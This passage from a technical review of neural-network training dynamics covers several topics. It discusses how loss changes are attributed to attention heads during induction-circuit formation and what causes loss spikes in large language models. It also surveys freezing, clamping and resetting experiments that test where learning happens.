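Vázquez and colleagues computed allocations for individual heads, separately for the query, key and value weights. Heads in the same layer often differed very little, but in some layers, including layers 3 and 7 of the next-token model, a few stood out. They interpreted this as a mixture of redundancy and specialization. But they summed the allocations over all of training and didn't test which heads were induction heads.

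A sum over the whole run is poorly suited to studying a short transition, particularly since heads can change function. In OLMoE, Xu found that the two heads that were strongest when the induction circuit formed had selectivity scores of 165 and 156 for the induction pattern, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. The total for such a head would mix its contribution during the transition with the effects of everything it learned or lost later.

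Olsson and colleagues used ablation instead of gradients and came closer to dividing up the transition itself. They recorded the change in loss on each of 10,000 tokens between the start and end of the window. They then removed one head at a time, recorded the resulting change in loss on the same tokens, and took the dot product of the two lists. This product was negative for induction heads, so removing them tended to reverse the transition's changes in loss on individual tokens. Unlike allocations, these scores don't add up to the total change, and they depend on what the rest of the network does with the head's output at the checkpoint.

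No one seems to have published loss change allocations for individual heads during the formation of an induction circuit. Calculating them would take far less computation than measuring curvature. With a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 5,000 to step 20,000 of Hoogland and colleagues' model, Simpson's rule would require about 600 gradients, compared with 384,000 Hessian-vector products for the eigenvalues. If the sum for an interval doesn't match the measured change in loss, using more gradients along the line between the two checkpoints would reduce the error.

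The slopes can also be computed on text other than the training text. With repeated random tokens, the allocations would divide up only the improvement in induction. Of that model's two induction heads, 1:7 formed before 1:6, so 1:7 should also receive credit first on that text. This is a fairer first test than dividing credit between an induction head and a previous-token head, because 1:7 and 1:6 do the same job in the same layer.

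## Tracing loss spikes to embeddings, attention logits and the output layer

A loss spike is a sudden and usually temporary rise in the loss. Researchers have tried harder to locate spikes in large models than any other training transition, because a bad spike can ruin an expensive run. Most explanations involve the embeddings, the attention scores or the output layer. Researchers have also designed fixes for each of these places, and testing the fixes provides experimental evidence about what causes spikes.

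The source of a loss spike is hard to locate because a disturbance in one layer spreads through the whole network in a single training step. The forward pass carries it to every later layer, and the backward pass carries its effects to every earlier one. The first layer with an abnormal gradient can therefore be far from the layer where the problem started.

### The spike record of six language models

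The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, published a detailed record of spikes in six language models. The team scored each training step by how far the loss $y_t$ was above its recent median $m_t$:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their median. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once it stays below 2 for three steps. The team often responded to a spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint, so the table separates spikes in the final training history from those on branches that the team discarded.

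| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 |
| 36B (uses about 4B per token) | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 |
| 375B (uses about 23B per token) | 450,000 | 154 | 222 |

The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, yet the smaller one had almost seven times as many spikes. Unusual batches alone can't explain that difference.

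One episode in the 375B run suggests that the model's state matters too. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes soon appeared. If the replays used the same batches, neither the data nor the checkpoint alone was enough to cause a spike.

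### Adam's memory of past gradients

A common explanation is that the loss becomes more sharply curved as it falls, until the optimizer's steps are too large. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, found that Adam can produce spikes without any change in curvature. Adam divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient called the second moment:

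$$v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2 .$$

Bai and colleagues trained a single weight $\theta$ on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is always 1. Plain gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked at far lower ones:

1. As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradient shrinks, and $v$ shrinks with it.
2. Dividing by a smaller $\sqrt v$ raises the preconditioned curvature until training becomes unstable.
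3. The gradient starts to grow, but it is still small compared with the gradients that $v$ remembers, so $v$ keeps falling.
4. The gradient eventually becomes large enough to raise $v$, which shrinks the steps and lets the loss recover.

In one run with $\beta_2=0.99$, the third stage lasted from about step 782 to 845. Without new gradients, $\sqrt v$ falls by about 0.5% per step, so over 63 steps the preconditioned curvature would rise to about 37% above the stability threshold. When the researchers lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.5 and also reduced momentum, $v$ kept up with the gradient, and the loss only oscillated.

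They then looked for the same process in an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on artificial reasoning problems. Before each of the run's seven loss spikes, the norm of $v$ for the embedding and the value weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step. This almost exactly matches $\beta_2=0.999$, the factor by which $v$ decays each step when new gradients add nothing to it.

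This points to two kinds of parameters, but a falling $v$ is only half of what instability requires. A block with very little raw curvature could lose nearly all of its $v$ and remain stable. The researchers' measure of instability does include curvature, but it covers the whole network. With $\hat H$ for the preconditioned Hessian, including a correction for momentum, it is the curvature along the gradient:

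$$\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}=\frac{g^\top\hat Hg}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

In a small two-layer network trained with Adam, the largest eigenvalue of $\hat H$ sometimes crossed the threshold without a spike, but spikes occurred only when $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ crossed it. In the transformer, periods when $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ stayed above the threshold for three consecutive steps matched all seven spikes. That test uses the value from the following step, so it confirms that a spike is starting but doesn't forecast it. To locate the instability, a researcher could split $g^\top\hat Hg$ into one term per block, $g_b^\top(\hat Hg)_b$, which would include the cross blocks.

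Bai and colleagues also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens and closely examined one of its loss spikes, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. Gradient norms in some layers fell before the spike, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ crossed the threshold as the spike began.

Lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the number of spikes in both models, which is good evidence that Adam's long memory contributes to them. The result is weak evidence about where the spikes start, because the change affects every weight. Lowering $\beta_2$ only for the embedding and value weights would test whether the spikes start there. The K2-Horizon models used $\beta_2=0.95$ and still had hundreds of spikes, so a shorter memory doesn't prevent all of them.

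### Small embeddings and rare tokens

This process could plausibly start in the embedding, because a token's embedding gets a gradient through the model's input only when the token appears in a batch. Suppose a token has been absent for so long that its $v$ is nearly zero, and then appears once. With Adam's default settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ for momentum and $\beta_2=0.999$, that one appearance eventually moves each of its embedding weights by about 32 times the learning rate, compared with about 6 times if $\beta_2=0.95$. So the repair of Bai and colleagues should help embeddings of rare tokens in particular, although they didn't test this explanation.

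Takase and colleagues have proposed a different reason for spikes, which is that small embeddings cause large gradients. When a normalization step divides a vector $x$ by its typical entry size $r$, the gradient on its way back passes through the matrix

$$\frac1r\Big(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\Big).$$

If the entries of the embedding $x$ have a typical size of 0.02, the first normalization multiplies the gradient by 50, except for the component along $x$, which it removes. The warning signs would be small embedding entries and a large gradient norm for the embedding matrix. The fix is to enlarge or normalize the embeddings before they enter the first layer.

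In this account, the gradient is large at the embedding because the next component multiplies it. Enlarging the embeddings directly reduces that multiplication. It also makes each early module's output a smaller share of the residual stream, so the early layers change the stream less. If the spikes stopped, either effect could be the reason.

### Attention scores that keep growing

Papers on training stability usually call attention scores "attention logits". The standard design does not limit their size. If a head's query and key weights both grow by 10%, its scores grow by 21%. Wortsman and colleagues studied this growth as a source of instability. Zhai and colleagues studied a related symptom, entropy collapse, in which a head's attention concentrates on very few tokens. The entropy of an attention pattern is $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$, where $a_j$ is token $j$'s share of the attention. For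 100 tokens with equal shares, it is 4.6 nats. If one token's score is 10 higher than each of the others, that token gets 99.6% of the attention, and the entropy falls to about 0.05 nats.

Large scores make the attention pattern sensitive to small percentage changes in the scores, as well as concentrated. Suppose two tokens have scores of 100 and 98, so the first gets 88% of the attention. If a training step lowers the first score by 2% and raises the second by 2%, the second token gets about 88% instead. With scores of 10 and 8, the same percentage changes would leave the first token with 84%.

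*MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how strongly an attention pattern can respond to changes in its input. The limit grows with the query and key weights but shrinks exponentially as the top score's lead over the second increases. Large weights are therefore more of a concern when the top two scores are close than when one is far ahead. But when a head puts nearly all its attention on the wrong token, training can't easily correct it, because the query and key gradients depend on the spread of attention and almost vanish.

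The largest attention score and the attention entropy are measured for each head, so they can locate a problem more precisely than a gradient norm for a whole layer. But low entropy is also normal in a working head. An induction head concentrates its attention when it finds a match, so an alarm based only on low entropy would also go off when induction heads form.

The usual repair is query-key normalization, which fixes the typical size of the entries in each query and key vector before the dot product. In a head with 64 dimensions, normalized vectors have a length of 8, so no score can exceed 8 unless the model learns a scale factor. The normalization applies to all heads, including those that had no problem.

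Moonshot AI instead clips individual heads when training Kimi K2, a large open-weight language model. If a head's largest score exceeds a threshold, that head's query and key weights are scaled down. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, halving both matrices would bring the score back to 100. The list of clipped heads shows which heads had large scores at which steps, but it doesn't establish that any of them would have caused a spike.

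### Output logits and rounding error

The best-tested explanation that traces loss spikes to a specific part of the model concerns the output layer. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used query-key normalization in every run to rule out growing attention scores as a cause, and still got spikes. They studied a slow kind they call a "time bomb", in which a model trains normally for a long time before its loss rises and never recovers.

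The process starts with a drift that earlier researchers traced to Adam. The output matrix $E$ has one row per vocabulary token and turns the final vector $h$ into logits $z=Eh$. If $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for $E$ is $(p-y)h^\top$. Both $p$ and $y$ sum to 1, so the gradient's rows sum to zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the average row of $E$ unchanged.

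Adam divides each entry by its own $\sqrt v$, which breaks this balance. Suppose the slopes for three tokens are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0. Dividing them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 gives −1, 3 and 2, which sum to 4. Repeated updates of this kind can move the average row, and the average logit with it, further from its starting point.

In exact arithmetic, this drift would be harmless. It adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax depends only on the differences between them. The gradient that reaches the rest of the network doesn't change either. If $\mu$ is the average row, removing it from $E$ gives

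$$E^\top(p-y)-\mu\sum_i(p_i-y_i)=E^\top(p-y),$$

because the sum is zero.

However, computers don't store the logits exactly. Most large training runs use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which larger numbers are further apart. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring values differ by about 0.03, but between 256 and 512 they differ by 2. For example, if two tokens have logits of 5.5 and 6.5, the second is 2.7 times as likely as the first. If drift adds 300 to both, the logits become 305.5 and 306.5, and BF16 rounds both to 306, which makes the two tokens equally likely.

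To test whether rounding causes the failures, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. Models that used BF16 throughout that layer failed first, and those that stored weights in 32 bits but calculated in BF16 failed later. All five runs with 32-bit arithmetic remained stable to the end, even though their logits also grew.

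Growing logits alone can't cause a time bomb, because they grew in the stable runs too. The rounding error in the logits followed the failures more closely, growing by orders of magnitude before each one. The researchers measured this error by recomputing the logits in 32-bit arithmetic from the same final vectors and taking the typical difference between the two versions.

Three other repairs also prevented time bombs and kept the rounding error small:

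- **z-loss** adds a penalty of $\lambda\log^2\sum_j e^{z_j}$ to the loss, which discourages the logits from moving far from zero as a group.
- **μ-centering** subtracts the average row from the output matrix after every step.
- **SGD with momentum**, applied only to the output matrix, preserves the zero sum, so the drift doesn't begin.

These experiments locate the failure in the output layer unusually well because the researchers changed only that layer's precision. However, they chose conditions that make failures happen sooner, including learning rates well above normal and no weight decay. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

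### Why trouble appears in early layers

Each module rescales the gradient during backpropagation, so an early layer can have an extreme gradient even if its own weights are fine. Two studies of failed training runs illustrate this, one with very large gradients and the other with very small ones.

In one kind of loss spike, gradients vanish. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, trained a 48-layer Post-LN model with about 180 million parameters. It trained steadily for 40,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 its loss jumped at about step 2,644. The vectors at different text positions became nearly identical, and the loss afterwards stayed close to that of a model that predicts every token at its overall frequency.

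Wang and colleagues recorded each layer's gradient norm between steps 2,640 and 2,650. Over those ten steps, the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in the later layers changed much less. For a module whose output sum is $y$, with $d$ dimensions, they derived this limit for the case in which all positions have the same vector:

$$\lVert\text{gradient before the module}\rVert\le\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert y\rVert}\,\lVert\text{gradient after normalization}\rVert .$$

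The fraction is the effect of normalization, which shrinks the gradient when $y$ is large and magnifies it when an embedding is small. The factor $\alpha$ measures how much the attention module or MLP enlarges the gradient. During the jump, $\alpha$ rose in most layers but stayed below 2.5, and $\lVert y\rVert$ grew more than enough to offset the rise. In most of the measured layers, the product fell below 1 shortly after the jump began, so the shrinking compounded from layer to layer.

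A researcher looking for the largest change in gradient norm would therefore pick the early layers, although the shrinking happens in the layers above them. The measurements also provide a better explanation of why the model can't recover than of why it collapsed. Wang and colleagues say they don't know what triggers the jump at a particular step.

In the second study, gradients explode. Ren and colleagues followed a failing model with 5 million parameters and measured the stable rank of its weight matrices,

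$$\mathrm{srank}(W)=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2},$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix with 64 equal singular values has a stable rank of 64. If one of them becomes eight times as large as the rest, the stable rank falls to about 2, because the matrix now acts mostly along one direction. In the first several layers, the average stable rank fell sharply at around step 20,000, before the gradients exploded. Neighbouring layers also became more aligned, meaning that the direction one layer stretches most was increasingly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

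Ren and colleagues proved that if each of $L$ layers can stretch a vector by a factor of at least $M$, and neighbouring layers have an alignment of at least $a$, the whole stack can stretch a vector by at least $(aM)^L/a$. With 24 layers, a stretch of 1.5 and an alignment of 0.8, this lower bound is about 100. Their link from stable rank to stretch is weaker, because for attention modules and MLPs they show that a low stable rank raises an upper limit on the stretch, but the proof needs a lower limit.

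Every 100 steps, their repair, MSign, makes all the nonzero singular values of a matrix equal and then restores the matrix's overall norm. It prevented failures in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. Applying it only to attention weights, particularly the output weights, was enough, while applying it only to MLPs didn't work. This difference is stronger evidence for a role of attention weights than the success alone, but it doesn't test whether the early layers matter more than the late ones. Equalizing the singular values is also a drastic change, so it could prevent an explosion that had started for some other reason.

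### Simulating spikes one layer at a time

*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* offers a way to study where spikes start without attributing them to any particular kind of weight. It treats each layer as a simple model with a fixed quadratic loss. Randomly choosing training examples makes the weights wander. The effects of this wandering average out if the curvature is spread over many directions, but if a few directions have far more curvature than the rest, the loss surges whenever the weights move along one of them.

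The theory also helps distinguish spikes from ordinary fluctuations. Two runs with the same data order but different starting weights had nearly the same small fluctuations in training loss but spiked at different steps. The gradient spikes that Emadi saw at the same steps in runs with different seeds may therefore have been closer to ordinary fluctuations caused by the data.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with $\beta_2$ set to 0.95, and two more with $\beta_2$ at 0.999 to provoke spikes. They then simulated the next 1,500 steps for six MLP matrices, starting from the checkpoints at step 21,000. The simulations had clear bumps for both models with the higher $\beta_2$ and were smoother for the third. But only one of the two models with bumps spiked over the next 1,000 steps, and the simulated bumps moved when the researchers changed the random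 seed. The method can therefore indicate that a model is prone to spikes, but not when or in which layer the next one will start.

The researchers also measured how much the loss would have changed if one layer had moved as it did in training while all the others kept their step-21,000 weights. This resembles loss change allocation, with a separate term for curvature. During the real spike, the curvature term jumped in several layers at once and stayed high, even though the whole model's loss came back down. The gradient term was about 20 times larger, rising in some layers and dropping in another. Adding up the layers' separate effects can't reproduce the recovery in the whole model's loss, which suggests that interactions between layers are part of the spike.

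### How much warning the gradient norm gives

These studies report changes in individual layers before or during a failure, but evidence from *K2-Horizon* suggests that monitoring gradients would give engineers little time to intervene. For the 375B model, the K2 Team estimated how the chance of a spike depends on the gradient norm over the preceding steps. Only the norm over the last ten steps was clearly predictive. A rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and by 1.8 in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team adds that a rise so close to the onset may already be part of the spike.

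An increase of this size has little practical use because spikes are rare. In the first phase, the final history has 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one every 2,500. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises that to about one in 1,300, so nearly all alarms would be false.

This result is about the gradient norm of the whole network, which can barely change even when a single layer's gradient changes a lot. If 48 layers had equal gradient norms and one fell to zero, the total would fall by 1%. If half of them fell to zero, it would fall by 29%. The drop in some layers' gradients that Bai and colleagues saw could therefore happen without a noticeable change in the total. But they illustrate this drop with a single spike, so it isn't clear how often the same drop occurs with no spike afterwards.

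The difference in $\beta_2$ may also matter. Without new gradients, $v$ takes about 690 steps to halve when $\beta_2$ is 0.999, but only about 14 when it is 0.95. If an outdated $v$ caused some of the K2-Horizon spikes, it would have done so too quickly to give hundreds of steps of warning.

### Repairs that work in more than one place

Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes, which recover, and their results show that a successful repair can be misleading about where the problem is. These spikes occurred in models whose normalization steps had no learned weights. Adding those weights greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of runs they compared, which suggests that the problem was in the normalization. But repairs for the output layer, such as z-loss and μ-centering, were also effective against fast spikes in models without those weights, which on its own would suggest that the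 problem was in the output layer.

Both can be right if a spike needs several conditions at once. The learned normalization weights also reduced the growth of the output logits, so the two repairs may interrupt the same process at different points. If so, we can learn from each repair something the spike depends on, but not where it began.

Changing the data gave a similar result. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. When the researchers instead skipped the batches that had set off a spike, another soon followed, because the model was still vulnerable.

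The 32-bit output layer is better evidence because it removed only the rounding error and the failure, and left the earlier stage, logit growth, in place. A comparable test for attention would let a head's scores grow but prevent its attention pattern from becoming concentrated. A test for the embedding would leave the embeddings small but limit the gradient that comes back through the first normalization.

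## Testing a location by freezing, resetting or clamping parts during training

When a head's curvature jumps just as an induction circuit forms, the head may be part of the circuit, or its curvature may have risen because an earlier layer changed the inputs it receives. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to interfere with the head and see what happens to the transition.

Interfering with saved checkpoints isn't enough, because the training run that produced them stays the same. The toy loss $L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, in which a circuit works only as well as the product of its three parts, shows why. All three parts start at 0.1 and learn by gradient descent with small steps, except those that the researcher keeps at their final value of 1:

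| Parts kept at 1 throughout training | Time until $abc$ reaches ½ | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | Long plateau, then a sudden fall |
| $c$ | 2.3 | Short plateau, then a fall |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.6 | Exponential fall from the start |

Now suppose the researcher trains all three parts normally and sets $b$ and $c$ to 1 only for a moment at each checkpoint, to see how much $a$ has learned. At time 5, $a$ is only 0.2, compared with 0.99 in the run that kept $b$ and $c$ at 1. The other two parts delayed $a$, but the checkpoint test makes it look as though $a$ goes through a sudden transition of its own. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues demonstrate this with a similar toy model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, and conclude that measurements on checkpoints are correlational even when each one involves an ablation.

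### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Stops updating a part's weights at a chosen step | Does the transition still happen if this part learns nothing more? |
| Resetting | Returns one part of a trained model to its initial or earlier weights | Does the trained model need what this part has learned since then? |
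| Re-randomizing | Gives one part of a trained model new random weights | Would any random weights do as well as the original ones? |
| Clamping | Holds an activation or attention pattern at a chosen value during training | How does the rest of the network learn if this part already works, or never does? |
| Penalizing | Adds a term to the loss that discourages a structure | What does the model learn when that structure is costly? |

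Resetting and re-randomizing test a trained model, while the other three change how the model trains. Researchers can also change the architecture or the training text. In an extreme form of freezing, Muşat and colleagues let only three of 19 directions change.

To freeze a head when training with Adam, the researcher has to skip the update to its weights. Setting the head's gradient to zero isn't enough, because momentum and weight decay continue to move the weights.

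### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues used a task with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by a label, then one of the images again, and the model has to predict that image's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorize them. The standard version has 50 characters and 5 labels, which gives 78,400 training sequences. The model has two attention layers of eight heads and no MLPs.

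For the main experiments, the researchers kept only one second-layer head, number 3. They then supplied different parts of the circuit in perfect form from the start of training:

| Part supplied | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
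| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | The first layer's contribution and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
| The second-layer head's attention pattern | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

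The paper's text gives these durations in "iterations", but a standard run has only about 31,000 training steps, so they must be sequences.

As in the toy loss, the sudden drop gives way to an exponential fall only when a single part remains to be learned. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the circuit into three interacting parts: the previous-token step, matching and copying. Experiments with different data support this division. More characters made only matching take longer to learn, and more labels made only copying take much longer. The main results held across five random initializations.

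These clamps are a good test of which computations depend on each other, but they test location poorly because the researchers chose which head received the perfect attention pattern, and another head would probably have worked as well. Clamping shows that further learning depended on a certain computation, but freezing is better suited to showing which head would have provided it.

The clamps act on activations because the researchers found that supplying trained weights can be misleading. They trained only a new second layer on top of a first layer from a trained model. The second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same random initialization. With a first layer from another initialization, the necessary information lay along different directions in the residual stream, so the second layer had to learn to read from those directions.

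Clamping too many heads can also impair training. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

### Weaker clamps

Singh and colleagues also tested how strongly a head has to attend to the correct label before the plateau disappears. They clamped head 3 to an imperfect attention pattern and left the other second-layer heads free to learn. The pattern's strength is the attention on the correct label minus the attention on the wrong one, so a strength of 0.4 means 0.7 on the correct label and 0.3 on the wrong one.

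As the strength decreased from 1 towards 0, the exponential fall slowed and then turned back into a plateau followed by a sudden drop. At 0, the clamped head didn't distinguish the labels, and the network learned the task with its other heads.

At a strength of −1, the head attends only to the wrong label, yet the loss again fell exponentially. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Any reliable clue to the answer can remove the plateau, so a faster transition doesn't show that the network would normally have used the computation the researcher supplied.

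### Training with one or two heads

The same study shows that removing a head can fail to reveal its role when other heads perform the same function. In the fully trained model, accuracy stayed at about 98% without head 3, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. But accuracy also reached about 98% when head 3 was the only second-layer head left.

The researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head at a time to see whether it needs several heads while it learns. Each of the eight heads eventually learned the task, though later than the full network did. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to form in the full network. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. Training head 3 with any one other head produced a loss curve close to that of the full network.

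If a researcher correctly predicts that head 3 will become the induction head and freezes it, the transition will probably still happen, but a little later and in another head. Checking only whether the transition happens would make the prediction look wrong. It is better to measure the delay and check which head took over.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a different kind of substitute in language models, heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. After the researchers removed the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The damage would look severe in a test of exact copying but mild in a test of meaning, so how important a head seems depends partly on the test.

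### Supplying or weakening attention in another task

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) extended this kind of test to a transition without an induction circuit. A one-layer, one-head transformer reads 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Each output depends on only one or two of the inputs, so the best attention pattern is known in advance.

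During training, the researchers multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant. Multiplying by 10 from the first step made the model learn sooner, and multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 kept it on the plateau much longer. This attention normally starts to rise before the loss falls, and the experiment adds evidence that its slow growth delays that fall.

They then took parts from a trained model, fixed them, and retrained everything else from random weights. Fixing the query, key and embedding weights removed the plateau, but fixing the MLP or the embeddings instead did not. This comparison is closer to a test of location than speeding up attention alone, because it uses other parts of the same network as controls. Fully trained weights worked here, unlike in the two-layer experiment, probably because the researchers fixed the embeddings along with the attention weights, so the attention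 layer still received its inputs along the directions it had been trained to use.

### Changing the architecture or the training signal

When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in 2022, they removed the need for a previous-token head. Their "smeared key" design mixes each key with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In a text that contains A B and later A again, B's key now includes part of A's key, so a head in the first layer can match it.

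One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely develop, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that a lack of information about the previous token had been limiting in-context learning. The experiment doesn't identify a particular head, because it changed every head. Olsson and colleagues also caution that larger models may have other mechanisms that the experiment doesn't test.

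Later work has narrowed the interpretation of their in-context learning score. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict by copying, which was 31.7% of the training text. Those tokens stayed in the models' input.

The sudden drop in loss disappeared, and by the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than in an ordinary model. But the model still learned tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. Over 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Learning these tasks therefore doesn't seem to require the full induction transition, although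 the model did form some weak induction heads. The main comparison used one random seed, with two supplementary runs.

This experiment's control is worth reusing, because training on fewer tokens could by itself harm copying. The control model ignored as many tokens as the model that ignored copyable tokens, but they were chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model that ignored copyable tokens.

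*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) took the opposite approach and gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in head for copying. On sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The result of an intervention therefore depends on the rest of the network, because heads can take over a job that another head no longer does, and can fail to develop when something else already does it.

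### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied a transition in BERT, which learns to fill in masked words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some heads abruptly begin to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb's object. The loss falls steeply over the same period, and soon afterwards the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

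To test whether the attention pattern matters for the ability, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_i\;\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j).$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages the pattern and a negative one encourages it. Because the penalty uses the largest weight, the model shouldn't be able to avoid it by moving the pattern to another head. This helps when heads are redundant, but it also means the experiment tests an attention pattern instead of a location.

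These are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the grammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

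Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. The model still scored 0.67, well above guessing, so Chen and colleagues go somewhat too far in calling the pattern necessary for complex grammar. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammatical abilities.

The experiment also shows that suppressing one structure can change the rest of training. With the pattern suppressed, the loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000, well before the usual transition, which suggests that the model was learning another strategy. When the researchers lifted the penalty early, the grammatical pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it much later, the pattern never rose suddenly. Lifting it while the other strategy was forming produced the worst models. The effect of an intervention can therefore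 depend as much on its timing as on its target.

Lan and colleagues' freezing experiments on image networks and the repairs for loss spikes are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

### Resetting whole layers

Resets are much easier to do because they need only saved checkpoints. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) trained image networks and then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, without retraining.

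In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its starting weights ruined the predictions, but resetting any one of the later layers reduced accuracy only slightly. Giving any layer new random weights instead reduced the network to guessing. The later layers had learned little that the network needed, but the rest of the network had adapted to their particular starting weights. A test with new random weights would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much the later layers had learned.

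The distance a layer's weights had moved didn't clearly predict whether the network could tolerate resetting that layer. This was an early reason to be cautious about using the size of a change to locate learning.

Resetting several layers together can also give a different answer from resetting them separately. In deep ResNets, most blocks tolerated a reset individually, but the network failed when Zhang and colleagues reset them all at once. They also trained networks in which those blocks stayed at their random starting weights, and others without the blocks. These are the error rates on ImageNet:

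| Network | Ordinary training | One block reset, average | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

In ResNet152, removing the frozen random blocks raised the error by nearly six percentage points, whereas ResNet50 did better without them. Freezing a part is therefore not equivalent to removing it, because a frozen part can still help or hurt performance. The same applies to heads. Bietti and colleagues left several value and output matrices at their random starting values, and the induction circuit still formed, so freezing only those weights might not prevent a head from taking part.

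The most informative resets use checkpoints from just before and just after the training transition. If resetting a head to the earlier checkpoint raises the loss on repeated text and resetting it to the later one doesn't, the trained model probably uses something the head learned between them. But the other layers may have adapted to the head's later weights, so part of the increase in loss could come from a mismatch between those layers and the head's earlier weights.

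*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reset single heads in Pythia models to study how the models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. At each checkpoint, the researchers returned a candidate head's query and key weights to their step 1 values. They compared the damage with the damage from resetting control heads in the same layer, since changes in different layers can affect the final output differently.

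### Controls for removing a head

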